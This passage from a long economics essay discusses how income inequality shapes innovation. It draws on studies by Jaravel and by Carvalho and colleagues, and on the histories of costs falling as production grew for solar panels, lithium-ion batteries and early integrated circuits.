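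A new company has no luxury sales to protect, so it would keep the whole $4,000. When Foellmi and colleagues allow new companies to enter the market, those companies do all of the cost-cutting innovation, and there is more of it.

In this model, inequality therefore shifts innovation from cost-cutting towards new luxuries. The effect on overall growth depends on how much experience with mass production adds to the economy's general knowledge, and on the form that inequality takes. The income gap can widen, so that the poor fall further behind while the numbers of rich and poor people stay the same. Income can also become more concentrated, so that fewer people are rich and each of them is richer.

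| If general progress comes mainly from | A larger income gap | Higher income concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting and mass production | Lowers growth | Could raise or lower growth |
| New products | Raises growth | Raises growth |

If factories learn by doing, inequality becomes more harmful or less helpful. In a more equal society, households buy a narrower range of goods, so each industry makes more units and learns faster.

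Historical evidence for the model is only suggestive. Foellmi and colleagues contrast Japan, where incomes stayed fairly equal after the Second World War and companies became known for efficient production, with the United States, where income became more concentrated and research focused more on new products. But the two countries differ in many other ways.

### What happened to prices in American shops

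Comparisons between countries have not settled whether inequality slows growth. In Foellmi and Zweimüller's review, early studies found that it did. Some later studies linked inequality to faster growth in rich countries and slower growth in poor ones. Others linked inequality at the top of the distribution to faster growth and inequality at the bottom to slower growth. Records of what households buy show the mechanism more directly.

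Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used data from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly for the top fifth of households (incomes above roughly $100,000) than for the bottom fifth. Over eleven years, this made the bottom fifth's shopping about 7% more expensive relative to the top fifth's. Accounting for new products widened the gap to 0.88 points a year.

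Barcoded products such as food and toiletries make up only about 15% of household spending, according to Jaravel's later survey of the field, *Inflation Inequality* (2020). For all spending, the gap was 0.37 points a year. That measure uses official price data for 256 broad categories, so it may miss differences within them.

Jaravel argues that as demand from richer households grows, companies launch products for them, and the competition pushes down the prices of similar existing products. From 2004 to 2015, American sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year, against 2.8% for food as a whole. Over the same years, the price premium for organic spinach over ordinary spinach fell from 60% to 7%.

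Growing sales and falling prices could also go together because cheaper products attract more buyers, which is the problem Nordhaus raised about experience curves. To get around it, Jaravel used population changes among groups defined by age, education, race and region, which have different shopping habits. Jaravel held each group's habits fixed at their initial level and calculated how much demand for each product would change because some groups grew faster than others. These changes had little to do with the product's own price or quality. When they raised a product's demand growth by one percentage point, its annual inflation fell by 0.42 percentage points. Demand that was high but not growing did not have this effect.

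Jaravel estimates that companies' response to the changing distribution of income explains more than half of the gap in inflation between rich and poor. This is good evidence that companies focus on the groups whose spending power is growing. It also counts against the common idea that new products always trickle down, as in Joseph Schumpeter's account of capitalism bringing the queen's silk stockings within reach of factory workers. Jaravel points out that many markets are too separate for that to happen, since lower prices for one group's favourite products may not help a group that never buys them.

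But the study is weaker evidence about production costs, because narrower profit margins explain between half and all of the fall in prices. Organic spinach could get cheaper because more companies competed to sell it, even if growing it cost as much as before. Margins can shrink only so far, whereas learning can keep cutting costs for decades.

### What the top 1% buy

Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) studied the very richest households and reached a less comfortable result. Their slides for a talk in Tokyo, *The Innovation Engel Curve*, begin with a story told by Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union from 1946 to 1970. When he visited an automated Ford engine plant, a manager asked him how he was going to collect union dues from the machines. Reuther answered that what troubled him was "how to sell automobiles to these machines".

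Their data come from a financial technology company and cover 2.1 billion transactions by 604,499 American households between 2015 and 2019. The researchers grouped the names on the payment records into about 1.16 million firms and matched these with American patents from 2000 to 2014. For each household, they then averaged the patenting of the firms it paid, weighted by how much it spent at each. They used these averages to estimate how the innovation behind a household's spending changes with its income, adapting the Engel curve, which shows how spending on something changes with income.

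The top 1% bought from firms that were 35% less innovative than the firms everyone else bought from, based on a count of each patent and the later patents that cite it. The gap was 22% based on the patents' estimated financial value, which the researchers had only for companies listed on the stock market, and 30% when they used those companies to estimate values for the rest.

Some of the difference comes from firms that sell mostly to the rich. Carvalho and colleagues defined luxury firms as those that made more than half of their sales to the top 1% of spenders. They found 33,762 of them, about 3% of all firms. The top 1% spent 30% of their money at these firms, while other households spent less than 1%. Luxury firms held an average of about 5.8 patents, compared with 12.8 for other firms in the comparison.

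The researchers then built a model with two kinds of goods. Households buy mass-market goods until they reach a limit on each one, and spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods, which skilled workers make by hand. Only mass-market companies innovate, by creating new varieties. When the rich receive a larger share of income, spending shifts toward exclusive goods. That sector hires more workers, wages rise, and mass-market companies face higher costs as well as fewer sales. They can charge somewhat higher prices, because customers who have reached their limit don't care much about price. But under plausible conditions their profits still fall, and they create fewer new products.

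Carvalho and colleagues set the top 1%'s share of income in their model at 10% for the late 1970s and 20% for the late 2010s. Growth in American income per person fell from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s. In the model, rising inequality accounts for 40% of that fall, or about 0.19 percentage points of annual growth.

The 0.19-point drop in growth seems large given the spending data. It is about 9% of growth in the 1980s, but if a tenth of all spending moved to people whose purchases were 35% less innovation-intensive, the innovation behind total spending would fall by only about 3.5%. The model's figure is larger partly because scarce workers move to the exclusive sector, and partly because growth is again the interest rate minus a fixed impatience rate, so a given percentage fall in returns causes a larger percentage fall in growth.

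The result also depends on the assumption that exclusive goods never improve. If private clinics, custom software or business jets lead to innovations that others later use, inequality would do less damage. The exercise also doesn't test the many other causes economists have proposed for the slowdown, including an ageing population and smaller gains in education. The 40% estimate depends on the researchers' account of demand being right.

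### Why the two findings can both hold

Jaravel found that growing demand from the rich attracts innovation, while Carvalho and colleagues found that the rich spend less at innovative firms. These findings conflict partly because the studies define the rich differently. Jaravel's top fifth begins at about $100,000 a year and includes millions of families who shop in ordinary supermarkets. The top 1% in Carvalho and colleagues' transaction data have an average income of $546,000. A better yoghurt for the top fifth is still a mass-market product sold in large numbers, unlike a yacht for the top 1%.

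Rising income inequality can therefore have opposite effects on innovation, depending on who gains. If engineers and doctors earn more, the market for slightly better, more expensive products could grow. Spending could instead move to things that companies make in tiny numbers if the gains go to a small group of owners. The AI scenario is closer to the second case, though how close depends on how many people own shares in the companies that gain.

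The studies also measure different things. Carvalho and colleagues count patents at a point in time, while Jaravel follows changes in prices and in the range of products. A new kind of spinach counts as a new product for Jaravel but probably comes with no patent, so a sector with few patents could still gain many new products when its customers get richer.

*Transforming Luxury to Necessity* reports that firms with higher-income customers patent more, the opposite of what Carvalho and colleagues found. It also reports that greater exposure to inequality goes with weaker innovation overall, especially in products for poorer households. Both findings would make sense if companies develop products for well-off early buyers in the hope of selling to everyone later, because the research is less worthwhile if the mass market never develops.

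Patents are an imperfect measure of the innovation that lowers costs. Companies often keep improvements to their factories secret, and a patent on a product may do nothing to make it cheaper. Payment records also name only the business that took the money. When a family buys a television at a supermarket, the record shows the supermarket rather than the manufacturer with the display patents, and when a rich household pays an architect, it doesn't show the computers in the architect's office. It is hard to know whether correcting for this would widen or narrow the gap between the top 1% and everyone else.

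Neither study measures how many units companies made or what each one cost to produce. They are therefore better evidence of where companies direct their research than of whether the cost declines described by Wright's law would slow if more income went to the rich.

### How concentrated spending is

The size of any effect also depends on how much of consumer spending already comes from the rich. In 2025, Moody's Analytics, an economic forecasting firm, estimated that the top 10% of American earners accounted for almost half of consumer spending. Newspapers have widely repeated this figure, but other estimates are much lower.

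| Source | Period | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 2025 | – | – | Almost 50% |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics, experimental accounts | 2015–19 | 7.1% | 17% | – |
| Carvalho and colleagues, transaction data | 2015–19 | 4.9% | 12.3% | 19.3% |

Carvalho and colleagues check their own spending shares against the official ones for the top 1% and 5%, which also put a rough upper limit on the share of the top 10%. Households between the 95th and 99th percentiles account for about 9.9% of spending, or 2.5% per percentile. Each percentile between the 90th and 95th is unlikely to account for more than that, so the top 10% can't account for much more than 29%. If those five percentiles together account for about 7%, as they do in the transaction data, the top 10% account for about 24%.

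A rise from a quarter to a half within a few years is implausible, so most of the disagreement must come from the methods. Moody's infers spending from Federal Reserve data on what households earn and own. Errors in estimated savings therefore become errors in spending, and they matter most for the rich, who save the most. The official accounts include spending on a household's behalf, such as government-funded medical care, and including it makes the distribution more equal.

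The transaction data probably understate the share of the rich. The researchers removed extreme values and users with many linked accounts, who may be businesses or wealthy people. Households in the lowest quarter by income appear to spend $60,631 a year on incomes of $27,597, so the records probably miss some of their income, and some better-off people may be in the wrong group.

The top 10% probably account for closer to a quarter of consumer spending than a half, though their share may have grown since 2019. That means most spending still comes from households that depend mainly on wages, so a large loss of wage income would remove more of the current market than the Moody's figure implies.

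### Which goods fit the one-unit assumption

A group's share of spending can also differ from its share of units bought. If the top 10% of households did half of all consumer spending but every household owned one fridge, the top 10% would own only 10% of the fridges.

Fridges, washing machines and water heaters fit the assumption well. They also spread through the population roughly as Matsuyama's model predicts. Foellmi and colleagues give the dates at which American ownership passed 1% and 50% of households:

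| Good | 1% of households | 50% of households |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1908 | 1924 |
| Fridge | About 1925 | 1938 |
| Television | 1948 | 1953 |
| Computer | About 1980 | About 2000 |

Falling prices were only one reason for these increases. Incomes were also rising, and television spread partly because the government lifted a wartime freeze on manufacturing and broadcasters built more stations.

Rich households tend to buy more kinds of things rather than more of the same thing. Foellmi and colleagues cite a 1984 study that found the richest group of American households bought about twice as many different goods as the poorest. But few goods perfectly fit the assumption that a household buys at most one of each. A rich family may own three cars and a television in every bedroom. It may also replace its phone every year while a poorer family keeps one for five years, so it buys five phones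 for each one the poorer family buys.

A rich person and a poor person may each own one phone, but the expensive phone often contains a larger and more advanced processor, so the one-unit assumption fits phones better than the chips inside them. Phone sales could fall by half while the area of advanced silicon that chip factories produce for phones fell by much less.

Some goods have no natural limit of one per household. Households can keep buying more electricity, air travel and data storage as their incomes grow, at least for a while. AI use may be similar, since one person can run a single chatbot or hundreds of automated assistants. The assumption of such a limit fits companies that buy computing power even less well, because the amount they want depends on what they expect to earn from it.

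## Solar panels and batteries: who bought the volume

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are two of the best-documented examples of Wright's law, each with a learning rate of about 20%. Their customers have ranged from space agencies to laptop buyers. A single power company can use a million solar panels, whereas few households want a second fridge.

At a learning rate of 20%, a product's cost halves each time its cumulative production grows about 8.6-fold, so each halving takes far more new units than the one before. A few customers can buy enough units for the early halvings, but the later ones need either very many customers or customers who each buy a lot.

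### Solar panels, from satellites to rooftops

Space agencies were the first regular customers for solar cells. The American satellite Vanguard 1 carried them into orbit in 1958, and satellites were the main use for years afterwards. Satellite owners would pay almost any price for a light, reliable source of power, but they needed very few cells.

In the 1970s companies began to buy solar panels for places without power lines. Oil companies put them on the warning lights of offshore platforms, and telephone companies put them on remote relay stations. The electricity was expensive, but it cost less than sending a boat or a helicopter to change the batteries. Governments also bought some panels, mostly for tests.

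Solar-powered calculators, the mass-market product of that period, added little to the total solar capacity sold. Japanese companies sold millions of them in the 1980s, but if each had a cell that delivered a hundredth of a watt in full sun, a million calculators would add up to 10 kilowatts, about as much as the panels on three household roofs.

Rooftop solar systems began to spread in the 1990s, with government help. In 1994 Japan began paying about half the cost of a home system. It cut the payment as prices fell and ended the programme in 2005, after about 250,000 homes had joined. A German law passed in 2000 made grid companies buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price was initially set at 50.6 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. A 3-kilowatt rooftop system in Germany produces about 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner could expect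 about €1,370 a year. Together with cheap government loans, this income made the purchase attractive.

The table shows how costs (in 2015 dollars) and factory sizes changed over this period. Both sets of figures come from Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. A module is a finished panel.

| Year | Module cost per watt | Typical factory output per year | Main customers |
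|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $29.07 | 1 megawatt | Companies with remote equipment, government projects |
| 2001 | $4.08 | 13 megawatts | Homeowners with subsidies, mostly in Japan and Germany |
| 2012 | $1.08 | 1,000 megawatts | Subsidised rooftops and solar farms, mostly in Europe |

Costs fell by about 9% a year between 1980 and 2001 and by about 11% a year between 2001 and 2012, when subsidised sales were growing fastest.

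### Who paid for the rooftops

German grid companies recovered the cost of the fixed payments through a surcharge on electricity bills. By 2014 the surcharge, which covered all kinds of renewable energy, had reached 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €218 a year for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The buyers of the panels were mostly homeowners, farmers and investors who had a roof or some land and could borrow money, but tenants who would never own a panel also paid the surcharge. It was a heavier burden for poorer households, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity, while much of the money went to people who were better off.

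In this way, millions of households each paid a little toward solar panels that hardly any of them would have bought at full price. A government could raise the same money by taxing company profits or by borrowing, so the scheme did not strictly need ordinary families to have money, but the German version did rely on them.

The formula for Wright's law gives a sense of what such a scheme costs. Suppose a product costs $100 after its makers have produced a million units, and customers will buy it without help once it costs $20. At a 20% learning rate, the cost reaches $20 after about 148 million units. Until then, the subsidy has to cover the gap between the cost and $20 on every unit:

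subsidy = ∫ (C(x) − 20) dx, from x = 1 million to x = 148 million

Making those units costs about $4.23 billion. Customers pay about $2.95 billion, and the subsidy covers the remaining $1.28 billion, or less than $9 per unit. At a learning rate of 15%, the makers would need to produce about 957 million units, and the subsidy would rise to $5.8 billion. Both figures assume that the cost falls only with production, not with time.

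The benefits also went far beyond the countries that paid. Atouife and Jenkins describe how early adopters such as Germany absorbed the high initial costs and later adopters benefited. Because modules are easy to ship, installations in Germany helped to lower the price of panels in India.

### Solar farms and Chinese factories

Demand that depends on government subsidies can disappear quickly. Spain offered generous payments for solar power and installed about 2.7 gigawatts of panels in 2008, more than any other country that year. The government then capped the scheme, and in 2009 Spain installed almost nothing. The industry survived because Germany, Italy and others were still buying.

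Until about 2010, Chinese companies exported nearly all the panels they made, mostly to Europe. According to Atouife and Jenkins, the exchange of knowledge between Western and Chinese firms in the early 2000s allowed rapid innovation, and the Chinese firms later took the lead in both cost and technology. When European governments cut their payments, China introduced its own fixed payment in 2011. Large solar farms, many owned by state power companies, became the main source of orders. China now installs more than half of the world's new capacity.

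By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10 a watt. Many were losing money at that price because the industry had built far more factories than it needed, so prices have fallen somewhat more than costs. Solar farms in sunny countries can now often compete without subsidies. They sell electricity to power companies and large businesses, and a single farm can use more panels than all the homes in a small city.

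### What made solar modules cheaper

To find out how much bigger factories, practice and research each contributed, Kavlak and colleagues built a model of a module's cost. In simplified form it is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power per module × yield)

Yield is the share of production without defects. Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment. The researchers assumed that these costs per module are proportional to a factory's annual output raised to the power −0.27, so doubling output cuts them by about 17%. Between 2001 and 2012 the typical factory's output grew from about 81,000 modules a year to 3.35 million, which on its own would have cut these costs by 63%.

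It is hard to divide the credit for a cost decline when several things improve together. Suppose a module needs half as much silicon as before, and silicon also costs half as much, so the cost of the module's silicon falls from $100 to $25. Either change alone would have saved $50, but together they save $75, not $100. Kavlak and colleagues split the total saving in proportion to the logarithm of each change's cost ratio. Here both ratios are 2, so each change gets half the credit, or $37.50.

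Applying this method to all parts of the model shows that no single improvement dominated the cost decline. The share of sunlight that modules turn into electricity rose from 8% in 1980 to 15.2% in 2012, which accounts for 23% of the decline. Cheaper non-silicon materials account for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16%, and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers (the slices of silicon that become cells) and larger factories account for 11% each, and better yield for 7%.

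The researchers then sorted these improvements by cause. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine work. They split the credit for materials other than silicon equally between research and scale, which includes cheaper bulk purchases. The period figures below are sums of their results under these rules.

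| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 46% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other causes | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The last column mostly reflects the early years, because $25 of the $28 fall in cost per watt happened before 2001. Weighting each period by its percentage decline instead would raise the share from scale from 22% to about 30%. So research mattered most while the industry was small, and volume mattered more once expanding factories could lower costs.

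Kavlak and colleagues report that an earlier breakdown, published by Gregory Nemet in 2006, attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while they attribute only 8% to them. Nemet assumed that all of a module's costs fall as a factory grows, and left out materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect of factory size only to the costs of running the factory. Their treatment seems more realistic, since a larger factory doesn't need less glass per panel, but the gap shows how much these percentages depend on the model. Both studies found that learning by doing was minor. That could partly be a matter of definition, since workers and engineers on ordinary production lines may have helped to make the thinner and larger wafers that the table lists under research.

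### How much the subsidised market contributed

Sales can pay for research as well as factories, so the market contributed more to the cost decline than the share for scale suggests. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market caused roughly 60% of the decline between 1980 and 2012. They count all the gains from scale and learning by doing, plus half of those from research, because companies and governments spent similar amounts on it. Even if company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the market's contribution would still be about a third.

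Kavlak and colleagues could not observe what would have happened without the subsidies. The economist Todd Gerarden estimated it in *Demanding Innovation* (2023), using a model in which competing panel manufacturers decide how much to invest in better technology. Subsidies make that investment more worthwhile in the model because companies expect to sell more panels. Gerarden found that subsidies raised worldwide solar adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, before counting the effect of any extra innovation. Counting the innovation increased the environmental and other public benefits by at least 22%. A subsidy in one country also raised adoption in others, because the same companies sell to all of them. In the model, subsidies can improve technology even if workers learn nothing from making panels. These results depend on how well the model describes the companies' decisions.

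Part of the cost decline came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mainly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed techniques for growing and slicing silicon crystals, so people who bought computers also helped to make solar panels cheaper. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the industry account for up to 23% of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012. By about 2006 the solar industry needed more silicon than the chip industry did. A shortage drove up the price of silicon until producers expanded, so for a few years higher demand made solar panels more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

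The solar researcher Martin Green objected that a breakdown of this kind misses chance encounters between people and events. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), he argued that solar power would probably still be expensive without them. One of his former students, Shi Zhengrong, founded Suntech, which became one of the first large Chinese manufacturers. If Green is right, the same subsidies might have achieved less in another country or decade, and a model that assigns percentages to causes can't capture that difference.

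### Batteries, from camcorders to cars

Lithium-ion batteries had ordinary customers who paid the full price from the beginning, whereas solar panels had almost none for their first few decades. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for camcorders, and over the next two decades most of the volume went into mobile phones and laptops. Households paid for the batteries as part of the price of the device. Early buyers of these devices were better off than average, but by the 2000s phones were a mass-market product even in many poor countries.

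Ziegler and Trancik (2021) combined 25 records of costs and prices in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* and found that the price of lithium-ion batteries per unit of energy stored has fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016, it fell by 13% a year, and by 20% with each doubling of the total capacity sold. For cylindrical cells, it fell by 24% with each doubling.

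Previous studies had estimated learning rates between 14% and 30%, largely because they used different price records. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the individual records into the future, the projected date for reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour varied by nearly 20 years, depending on the record.

Price per kilowatt-hour also leaves out part of what customers were paying for. People wanted small phones and laptops that lasted all day, so battery makers worked on fitting more energy into the same space. When Ziegler and Trancik included this gain in energy density, the learning rate rose from 20% to 27% for all cells and from 24% to 31% for cylindrical ones. They suggested that batteries for power grids might get cheaper even faster, because those batteries can be large and heavy.

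### What made batteries cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the solar study's method to a standard cylindrical cell. They estimated that production costs fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars. The earlier figure is uncertain because data from that time are sparse and the average selling price was much higher.

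Higher charge density was the largest cause, accounting for 38% of the decline. The capacity of a cell of the same size rose about 80%, from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. If each cell had cost the same to make throughout, this would have cut the cost per unit of charge by 45%. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the most expensive part of the cell, accounted for another 18% of the decline.

The typical plant grew from 27 million cells a year to 120 million, which accounts for about 8% of the cost decline. A general fall in the cost of running a plant of a given size adds about 6%, for a total of 14%, though the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 26%. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that public and private research brought about most of the decline and that economies of scale contributed less.

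These results complicate the use of volume in Wright's law, because researchers usually measure battery production in units of energy. If a factory makes and sells the same number of cells but each one holds 80% more energy, its output in kilowatt-hours grows by 80%. Some of the growth in volume that seems to lower costs is therefore the increase in energy per cell.

Sales mattered as well as research, because companies do not keep spending on a product that nobody buys. Ziegler told MIT News that much of the investment in research came after the batteries were already on sale, when some analysts had expected research to matter less. But research can serve ten million customers or a hundred million at nearly the same cost, so it depends less on sales than factory size does.

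### Selling to the rich first

The electric carmaker Tesla is the best-known example of a company deliberately starting with wealthy customers. In 2006 its chairman, Elon Musk, published a plan to sell an expensive sports car, use the money to develop a more affordable car, and use the money from that one to develop a still cheaper one. Tesla followed this order, starting with the Roadster, which went on sale in 2008 for about $100,000 and sold roughly 2,450 units. The Model S followed in 2012, starting at about $57,000, and the Model 3 in 2017, with an advertised price of $35,000.

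This fits Matsuyama's model, in which the rich buy first. But three facts make it a less simple example than it seems.

The learning curve for battery cells began before the Roadster. The car ran on about 6,800 cylindrical cells of the size used in laptops, and laptop buyers had already made those cells cheap. A Roadster's battery held about 53 kilowatt-hours, so all 2,450 cars contained about 0.13 gigawatt-hours. According to Bird (2026), worldwide battery demand passed 1,000 gigawatt-hours in the first seven months of 2026, as much as in all of 2023. At that rate, the world uses as much battery capacity about every 40 minutes as all the Roadsters contained. The Roadster did give Tesla experience in building battery packs, and it showed other companies that people would buy electric cars.

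Rich customers also did not pay for most of the development. Tesla did not make a full-year profit until 2020. It depended on shareholders, a $465 million government loan, tax credits for its customers and payments from other carmakers that needed to meet emissions rules. Shareholders funded years of losses because they expected Tesla to sell millions of cars.

Nissan began selling the Leaf, an ordinary family car, in 2010. China's government subsidised electric cars across the whole price range, and its cities bought large numbers of electric buses. By the end of 2017, Shenzhen had replaced its whole fleet of about 16,000 buses with electric ones. Batteries for buses and commercial vehicles cost $107 per kilowatt-hour in China and $207 elsewhere, according to the 2026 price survey. Chinese companies also pay less for materials and use cheaper types of cells, so city governments' orders explain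 only part of that gap.

The Model S shows how a few rich buyers can supply a lot of volume. Its largest battery at launch held 85 kilowatt-hours, so one person who bought that version added as much to battery production as 1,700 people who each bought a laptop with a 50-watt-hour battery. Solar calculators, by contrast, had millions of buyers but accounted for almost no solar volume.

A battery market limited to the rich would still have been much smaller. The world buys roughly 85 million cars a year. If only the most expensive 5% were electric, each with an 80-kilowatt-hour battery, they would need 340 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, about a fifth of current annual demand for all uses. Prices would probably still fall, but more slowly.

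### Record demand and a higher price

The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery prices every year since 2010. Its figures are for complete packs, which cost more than the cells alone. The average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars (BloombergNEF, 2025). In 2026 the average rose to $117.

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5% in 2026, from a restated 2025 average of $111 per kilowatt-hour to $117, both in 2026 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). This was only the second annual increase in the survey's history, and the average was still 92% lower than in 2010.

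BloombergNEF (2025) had forecast in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* that prices would fall again in 2026. Instead, demand for stationary storage, the batteries that store electricity for power grids and buildings, grew faster than supply. Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*, reported BloombergNEF's October forecast that storage installations would grow by 45% that year.

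| Type of battery pack, 2026 | Price per kilowatt-hour | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses, worldwide | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric vehicles | $104 | +2% |
| All uses, China | $88 | +2% |
| All uses, Europe | $130 | −4% |
| All uses, North America | $145 | +16% |

Taxes and trade policy explain much of the regional pattern. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, links the price increase in North America to tariffs and more local production, and the one in China partly to a new tax on batteries and smaller tax refunds for exporters. In Europe, cheaper Chinese batteries and more competition brought prices down.

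Wright's law describes how production costs fall over many doublings of cumulative output, so a price rise in a year of record sales doesn't contradict it. In any single year, changes in demand can push prices up or down, whatever happens to costs. The price of storage packs fell by 45% in 2025, when Chinese factories were making more cells than customers needed, and rose by 23% in 2026, when demand caught up, which left it roughly 30% lower than in 2024.

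If households suddenly bought fewer products, prices might well fall at first, as companies competed to sell their existing stock. The loss would come later, when those companies built fewer factories and cut back on research. Someone who watched only prices for the first year or two could conclude that nothing was wrong.

In the same year, households bought fewer electric cars than battery makers had expected, and businesses buying storage batteries took up part of the volume. These buyers include power companies, electric-car charging companies and the owners of AI data centres. Kothari reports that LG Energy Solution, SK On, General Motors and Tesla have all cut production of car batteries in the United States and moved towards storage. Factories can switch because the cells are similar, although storage often uses a cheaper chemistry.

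### Many units or many buyers

The histories differ most in who placed the orders and where the money came from.

| Stage | Who ordered | Who supplied the money |
|---|---|---|
| Solar: satellites | Space agencies | Taxpayers |
| Solar: remote equipment | Companies | The same companies |
| Solar: Japanese and German rooftops | Homeowners, farmers, investors | Taxpayers and electricity customers, as well as the owners |
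| Solar: large farms | Power companies, often state-owned | Lenders and electricity customers |
| Batteries: phones and laptops | Ordinary households | The same households |
| Batteries: early electric cars | Rich households | Car buyers, taxpayers, shareholders |
| Batteries: cheaper electric cars | Ordinary households | Car buyers and taxpayers |
| Batteries: grid storage | Power companies and other businesses | Lenders and electricity customers |

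Despite these differences, batteries and solar panels have become cheaper at a similar pace, as MIT News noted when Ziegler and Trancik's study came out. If household demand were especially effective at lowering costs, batteries should have improved much faster than solar panels, which hardly any household bought at full price until they were already cheap. Two technologies are a small sample, and their learning rates have the same problem of cause and effect as other experience curves. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that costs fall only with a mass consumer market.

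Selling large numbers of units was more clearly necessary, especially for solar panels. A factory that makes 3.35 million modules a year needs customers for all of them, and after 2001 the savings from scale were about as large as those from research. Batteries are weaker evidence because better cells cut costs more than bigger factories did. Battery makers might have made much of that improvement with fewer sales, if revenue still covered the research.

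Having many buyers may also have protected solar and battery makers when some customers cut back. When Spain stopped buying solar panels, Germany and Italy were still buying them, and when American drivers bought fewer electric cars than expected, power companies wanted batteries for storage. New customers also kept arriving who had reason to pay more than existing ones. Owners of remote equipment had no cheap alternative to solar power, and laptop buyers would pay extra for a light battery. An industry with one type of customer lacks this protection, even if that customer buys a lot.

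In both industries, the money still came ultimately from a broad public. Power companies pay for solar farms and storage with what they earn from households and from businesses, most of which sell to households. This is close to Martin Ford's point that every chain of sales ends with someone who wants the final product. Solar panels and batteries became cheap while most people's incomes were stable or rising, so their histories don't show what happens to large orders when the final customers can no longer pay.

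## Computer chips: from military buyers to consumers

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that holds many connected transistors, the tiny switches that computers calculate with. In 1962 the American government bought every integrated circuit that manufacturers shipped. Flamm (2004) calculated in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that by 2000 about seven-eighths of the world's semiconductors went into computers, communications equipment and consumer electronics. Chip prices fell steeply with both kinds of customer, but governments and consumers contributed different things.

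### Missiles and the moon

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce it the following year. Most private companies were doubtful. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers.

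NASA announced in 1962 that it would use computer chips in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both buyers accepted high prices because weight and reliability mattered so much. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's purchases at 200,000 chips for $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, at least as much as the whole industry's sales in 1962. By 1965 the Minuteman programme had become the largest customer.

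The table combines Slomovic's sales figures with average prices that the economist John Tilton compiled in 1971.

| Year | Chip sales | Government's share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
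| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government's spending on chips rose every year, from $4 million to $115 million, but its share of the market fell because other customers' spending grew faster. By 1966, the last year it bought more than half of all chips, the price had fallen by 90%.

Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Over that period, cumulative production grew about 3,000-fold and the price fell about 95%, which implies a learning rate of about 23%. Because output grew every year, these figures don't show how much of the price decline came from volume and how much from the passage of time.

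Part of the fall in the average price came from the change in customers. In the late 1950s the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private buyers did. If it still paid double in 1968, the shift towards private buyers would by itself have cut the average price by about 39%, compared with the actual fall of 95%. Some commercial chips were also cheap early on. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) priced a simple Fairchild logic chip at 99 cents, when the average chip cost more than $8.

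The government's orders helped more than its research money. In the 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way of shrinking electronics, and none of them led to the integrated circuit. Kilby developed his at Texas Instruments without government funding, though the company had military customers in mind. Once the chips existed, the government paid high prices for early units, which made it worthwhile for companies to start production. It also paid manufacturers before delivery and told them in detail what went wrong with their chips. It wanted more than one supplier for each chip, so companies had to share their designs and methods.

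### A rich customer falls behind

The military remained a large customer, but it lost its influence over the industry. It accounted for half of American semiconductor sales in 1960 and about 10% in 1979. Over the same period, the share used in consumer products such as calculators, watches and cars rose from 5% to 28%, and the share used in industrial equipment rose from 15% to 37%. Intel's first microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, began as an order from a Japanese calculator company and came out in 1971.

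According to Slomovic, chip companies then lost interest in military work because the military wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and it expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service. Its orders were also hard to predict. As companies designed for commercial customers instead, the chips in weapons fell behind those in ordinary products.

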